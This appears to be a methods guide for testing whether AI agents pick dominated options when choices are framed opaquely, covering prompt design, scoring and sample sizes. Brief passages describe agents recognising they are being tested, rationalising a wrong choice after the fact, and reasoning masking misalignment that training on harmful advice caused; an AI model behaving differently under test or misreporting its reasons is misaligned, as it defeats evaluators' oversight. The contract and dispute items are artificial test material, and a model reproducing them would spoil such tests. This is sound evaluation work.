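This is the opaque form. It follows Birnbaum's recipe, starting from an 88% chance of $140,000 and a 12% chance of $20,000. Contract 2 looks attractive because of the $132,000 in the middle row, but Contract 1 dominates it:

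| Profit | Chance of at least this much, Contract 1 | Chance of at least this much, Contract 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $24,000 | 94% | 88% |
| $132,000 | 88% | 88% |
| $140,000 | 88% | 82% |

The average profit is $125,840 with Contract 1 and $125,120 with Contract 2, a difference of $720. The transparent form splits the branches so that the chances match:

| Chance | Contract 1 | Contract 2 |
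|---|---|---|
| 82% | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 6% | $140,000 | $132,000 |
| 6% | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| 6% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

With its usual settings, Birnbaum's TAX model values Contract 2 at about $91,000 and Contract 1 at $67,000 in the opaque form. In the transparent form, it values Contract 1 at $77,000 and Contract 2 at $75,000. The opaque form should therefore mislead most people into choosing Contract 2, though an agent may respond differently.

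Both forms contain the same amounts and differ only in the number of branches, because a new amount can itself affect a choice. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Bernheim and Sprenger in which people valued a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. Writing the 60% chance as two 30% chances of $20 made almost no difference to the average valuation. The experimenters also made the two $20 prizes slightly unequal, which adds a distinct prize as well as a branch. A tester who did that in only one of the two forms could not tell whether the new prize or the extra branch had caused a gap.

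### Stating the goal and checking the forms

The prompt must specify what the company wants. It could state that the company prefers more profit to less and cares about nothing else in this choice, that the figures include all costs and penalties, and that the money would arrive on the same date under either contract. It should add that the company will never find out what the other contract would have earned, which removes regret as a reason to choose Contract 2. The prompt need not state how much the company dislikes risk, because Contract 1 is better regardless. It should not tell the agent to maximise the average profit, because that would give the agent a method that always produces the right answer.

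A stricter version of the test uses statewise dominance. The prompt describes 100 equally likely cases, numbered from 1 to 100, and the same case applies whichever contract the company signs. Contract 1 earns $140,000 in cases 1–88, $24,000 in cases 89–94 and $20,000 in the rest. Contract 2 earns $140,000 in cases 1–82, $132,000 in cases 83–88 and $20,000 in the rest, so in every case Contract 1 earns at least as much as Contract 2. Both forms of the prompt must include the case numbers, because otherwise the transparent form would contain more information.

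The sentences about the goal should be identical in both forms. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that small changes to such sentences can affect choices between a gamble and a sure amount. In some of their scenarios, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity. Choices also depended on who would benefit. The model Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself, but at 7.8 when choosing for a person.

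A program can then check each pair in the final text of the prompts:

1. Read the amounts and chances from both forms, and check that each contract's chances add up to 100%.
2. Merge branches with the same amount. Each contract must give the same list in both forms.
3. Find each contract's chance of paying each amount or more.
4. Accept the pair only if one contract stochastically dominates the other.

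The program should count chances in whole numbers out of 100, because rounding errors in decimal arithmetic can make equal sums look unequal. Both contracts have exactly an 88% chance of at least $132,000, so a tiny rounding error could make the program miss that one contract dominates the other.

### Order, labels and content

Each form needs four versions, with Contract 1 listed first or second and labelled A or B. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between tools in a public directory, using pairs of listings that differed in only one respect. The order of the listings affected every model's choices, though not always in the same direction.

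A position bias can remain even when the order is balanced. An agent that always picks the first contract will choose the dominated one in half the runs of each form, so its framing gap is zero even though it ignores the contracts. The tester should report the results for each order as well as the average. Offering two identical contracts, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios, shows the bias directly.

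New content makes it harder for the agent to answer from memory. In one prompt of a conformity experiment, Bose told Llama 3.3 (70B) that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's study and valued group harmony. The model followed the group in 46% of runs with Asch's lines, but in only 4% with invented symbols. For the same reason, a tester should avoid both Birnbaum's published numbers and words such as "gamble", "bias" and "experiment".

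The agent may still suspect that it is being tested. Kaplan (2026) addressed this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by comparing results from the questions that looked most like test questions with results from the others, and found no difference.

The test amounts should match those the agent will handle at work. An agent that always picks the option with the higher average payout cannot choose a dominated contract, but some agents may follow that rule only when little is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the smallest gamble at its average, but the largest at about 8% less. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10% to 24%. Good results with small amounts may therefore not carry over to large ones, although such caution is not a mistake in itself.

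### Separate sessions and several reasoning settings

If the agent sees both forms in one session, it can use the transparent form to answer the opaque one. Questions that are merely related can also influence each other. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and each of eleven sure amounts. Claude Opus 5's valuation of the gamble changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the eleven choices came together or in separate sessions. The valuations of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not change.

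Testing an agent only with reasoning on can miss a weakness. Kaplan trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether its general behaviour had become worse. With reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of this change, and the answers were then indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful.

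That experiment did not involve dominated choices, but an agent could similarly avoid the worse contract at a high setting and choose it at a low one. An owner might lower the setting to save time or money, so the tester should include the setting the owner plans to use and at least one below it.

The agent should also be tested at the temperature it will use at work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less. An agent that picks the worse contract in 40% of runs at its normal temperature may never pick it at a temperature near zero, so the test could miss errors the agent will make in use.

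### Did the agent misread the contracts?

Once the agent has chosen, the tester can ask for each contract's amounts and chances, and then ask which contract better serves the company's goal. The answers suggest where the fault lies:

| Agent's figures | Contract it calls better | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either | It misread or forgot the figures |
| Right | The dominated one | It compared the contracts badly |
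| Right | The better one | It did not act on its own judgement, or made a slip |

The tester should ask these questions after the choice, because an agent that has just listed the figures may compare them more carefully. But an agent asked afterwards may defend whatever it chose. To check for this, the tester can ask the same questions in new sessions in which the agent has not made a choice. If the agent names the right contract in those sessions but defends the wrong one after choosing it, its explanation is probably a rationalisation.

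The second question should refer to the company's stated goal, because a phrase such as "more likely to do better" is ambiguous.

### Gathering the figures from documents

An agent at work rarely gets the figures in a neat table, so in a more realistic version of the test it has to collect them from four files. Each supplier has a profit schedule, which gives the profit for each grade of delivery, and a forecast, which gives the chance of each grade.

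In the transparent version, both suppliers use the same four grades, with chances of 82%, 6%, 6% and 6%. In the opaque version, each supplier has its own three grades. Contract 1's grades have chances of 88%, 6% and 6%, and Contract 2's have chances of 82%, 6% and 12%. The files should have the same names and be about the same length in both versions, and the software should record which files the agent opens.

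The tester should compare the two document versions with each other rather than with the single-prompt version, which differs in too many ways. For example, *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask permission before acting, compares an offline setting with one in which the agent uses tools. The two settings also differ in answer format, in whether the agent sees a proposed action, and in whether it has to write the command itself. Any of these could explain a difference in the results.

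A third, intermediate version can include the text of all four files in the prompt. If the agent chooses well in this version but badly when it has to open the files, the problem is in finding or keeping track of the figures.

### Two decisions in separate sessions

A second design tests whether separate decisions add up to a dominated result. Suppose the company has two legal disputes, and an agent handles each one in its own session:

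| | Settle | Go to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against a supplier | Receive $56,000 | 30% chance of receiving $200,000, otherwise nothing |
| Claim by a customer | Pay $140,000 | 70% chance of paying $200,000, otherwise nothing |

The company cares only about the total, and the two arbitrations are independent. If the agent settles the first dispute and takes the second to arbitration, the company has a 30% chance of gaining $56,000 and a 70% chance of losing $144,000. If the agent instead takes the first to arbitration and settles the second, the company has a 30% chance of gaining $60,000 and a 70% chance of losing $140,000, which is $4,000 better in both cases.

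The tester can present the disputes in four ways: in separate sessions that each describe only one dispute, in separate sessions that each describe both, together in one prompt, and as a list of the four combinations with the outcomes added up. In the first arrangement, no agent could work out the combined result, so a dominated pair is the fault of the software that divided the work. If the agent picks the dominated pair in the second or third arrangement, where it sees both disputes, it has failed to combine them. If it picks that pair even from the list, narrow bracketing cannot be the cause.

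Let p be the share of sessions in which the agent settles the first dispute, and q the share in which it takes the second to arbitration. If the sessions are independent, the agent produces the dominated pair with probability pq and the better pair with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The first probability minus the second is p + q − 1. If p is 70% and q is 60%, the agent produces the dominated pair 42% of the time and the better pair 12% of the time. The tester should report both figures, because even random choices produce some dominated pairs.

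### Changing only the format

A third design keeps the words, figures and branches the same and changes only their layout on the page or in the data file. The supplier contracts could appear as plain lines, a table, a web page or JSON (a common format for passing data between programs). Allouah and colleagues varied the format of their shop listings this way.

The way the agent answers has to stay the same too. If it clicks a button on the web page but types a letter after reading the JSON, the tester has changed both the presentation and the answer format. In the experiment with the eleven sure amounts, changing the answer format shifted Claude Opus 5's valuation by 0.4 tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.2. All the figures should also be visible without scrolling or opening another page, because otherwise the test measures how well the agent searches.

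The contracts should appear in both opaque and transparent form in every format. A table might help an agent with the transparent form by lining up the matching chances, but it might make the opaque form more misleading by putting $24,000 next to $132,000.

### Scoring the results

The main scores are the violation rate in each form and the difference between the two rates, called the framing gap. A high rate in both forms is a serious fault, but the difference in wording did not cause it.

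The tester should also report the agent's average loss per decision, which for each pair is the violation rate multiplied by the difference between the two options' averages. An agent that picks Contract 2 in 30% of runs loses $216 per decision on average. An agent that picks a contract $12,000 worse in 3% of runs loses $360, so the agent with the lower violation rate can cost its owner more. Birnbaum's recipe produces only small differences between the options, so the average loss on such pairs is a poor guide to how much the agent might lose on, say, insurance.

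A tester should count refusals and unreadable answers separately, as in Bose's study. Suppose an agent picks the dominated contract in 10 of 100 runs of each form, but refuses to answer in 50 of the opaque runs. Leaving out the refusals would give a violation rate of 20% for the opaque form and 10% for the other. Including them in the total would give 10% for both. Since neither method is clearly right, the tester should report both results.

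Before testing an agent, the tester can run the scoring on simple programs whose results are known in advance:

| Program | Violations, opaque | Violations, transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher average | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always picks the first contract | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Adds up the listed amounts and ignores the chances | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The third program works because the amounts in the opaque form add up to $184,000 for Contract 1 and $292,000 for Contract 2, while those in the transparent form add up to $324,000 for Contract 1 and $312,000 for Contract 2. If the scoring does not show a 100-point gap for this program, there is an error in the scoring or the prompts.

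Kaplan also recommends what he calls a null test, in which the tester collects two sets of answers to the same form and compares them as if they came from different forms. The gap between the two sets should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of a gap between different forms could be noise.

### How many pairs does a test need?

An item is one pair of options, such as the two supplier contracts. The number of items a test needs depends on how small a gap the tester wants to detect. Suppose p and q are the violation rates in the two forms. With one answer per item in each form, Miller's formula becomes:

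n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here n is the number of independent items per form. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For rates of 2% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064, or about 134 items per form. Distinguishing 2% from 30% takes only about 23.

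The formula is approximate, especially when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 2%, a tester would expect fewer than three violations in 134 items. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free program that can check the number of items by simulating the test many times.

Even a test of this size measures the gap only roughly. If an agent makes 3 violations on 134 transparent items and 13 on 134 opaque ones, the gap is 7.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percentage points.

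Using the same items in both forms can make the test more sensitive. Only items on which the agent chooses differently between forms then count as evidence of a gap. If every item that produces an error in transparent form also produces one in opaque form, about 90 items are enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 10% rate. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, compares how many items produce errors only in opaque form with how many do so only in transparent form. If the counts are five and zero, the difference is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06), but if they are six and zero, it is (p = 0.03).

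A perfect score also needs a margin of error. An agent with a true violation rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 items without a violation, so a perfect score on that many items can't rule out a rate near 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 items.

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Four data formats make six pairs, and comparing each pair under three reasoning settings makes 18 comparisons. Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

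### Why repeated answers are not new items

Asking an agent about the supplier contracts 134 times takes less work than writing 134 different pairs, but it only shows how the agent handles that one pair. If the $132,000 happens to be an especially tempting middle prize, it will be just as tempting every time.

Suppose a tester collects 20 answers to each of 10 items, and the agent always picks the dominated option in one item and never in the other nine. Its violation rate is 10%. If the tester treats the 200 answers as independent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The correct calculation uses the ten item averages and gives a standard error of 10 points. Collecting more answers to the same items would not reduce this error, because the agent responds to each item the same way every time.

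Repeating questions helps when an agent's answers to the same question vary. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions are in the test.

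A new item needs different amounts and probabilities, and preferably a different story. Paraphrasing an item, swapping its labels or changing the order does not make it a new one. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most of his questions but counted each group as one independent question. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly draw items at random from the results, keeping all the answers to each item together, and see how much the gap varies.

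### Signs that a test has gone wrong

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The two forms are not equivalent | Merging the branches gives different lists |
| The prompt leaves the goal open | The agent's explanations mention things the prompt didn't settle, such as a supplier's reputation |
| The agent favours a position or label | Its choice changes when the contracts swap places or labels, even if they are identical |
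| The agent recognises the experiment | The gap changes with new stories and numbers |
| The agent only compares averages | It also prefers Contract 1 to a sure $125,120 in every run |
| The agent misreads the figures | It restates them wrongly after choosing |
| The agent doesn't find the figures | The record shows that it never opened one of the files |
| Reasoning hides a weakness | The gap is small at a high reasoning setting and large at a low one |
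| Refusals distort the rates | The agent refuses more often in one form than in the other |
| The tester counts repeats as items | The margin of error keeps shrinking as the tester adds runs but no new pairs |
| The test is too small | The confidence interval includes both zero and a gap large enough to matter |

An agent that only compares averages has not failed the test, but the tester can't conclude that it recognises dominance.

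### Testing for stable rankings instead

Economists can also test whether an agent chooses consistently by checking whether its choices fit a *random utility model*. In this model, the agent draws a complete ranking of the options from a fixed probability distribution each time it faces a menu, then picks the highest-ranked option available. Its choices may vary, but only because its ranking does. The agent passes the test if some distribution over rankings could produce its choices.

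Suppose an agent picks watch A 40% of the time when the only alternative is B, and 55% of the time when the menu also includes C. No single mixture of rankings can produce both results, because any ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B. Under such a mixture, adding C cannot make the agent pick A more often.

*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) applied the test to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The prompt told each model that it was buying an Apple Watch for itself and had to pick one from a list. The 8,807 menus were drawn from 18 watches and included every pair, every set of three and 3% of the larger sets. Each model answered every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, which produced about 17.6 million answers per model.

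Eighteen watches can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways. Existing methods did not finish the calculation within 24 hours, but a new method took about two minutes. Neither model's choices fitted any mixture of rankings. The distance from the closest mixture was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and this difference was significant at the 10% level. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted choice shares. With roughly 73,000 shares, these distances correspond to a typical difference of about 5 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

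This is strong evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show that either model chose dominated options. An agent can fail the test because an irrelevant third watch changes its choices, without buying a watch that is worse in every respect.

An agent can also pass the test and still choose badly. An agent that always buys the more expensive of two identical watches has a stable ranking. If an agent always buys the first watch listed, the random order makes it choose every watch equally often, which fits a mixture in which all rankings are equally likely.

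The dominance test is narrower and needs far fewer answers. It has 134 items in two forms, four arrangements of order and labels, and three reasoning settings, so it requires 3,216 answers if the agent answers each version once.

A tester can partly combine the two tests. Chang and colleagues show how to restrict the mixture to rankings that put one option above another. If a shop sold the same watch at two prices, the tester could exclude every ranking that put the higher price first, and an agent that consistently overpaid would fail. To find out whether the description caused the overpayment, the tester would still have to describe the same watches differently and compare the choices.
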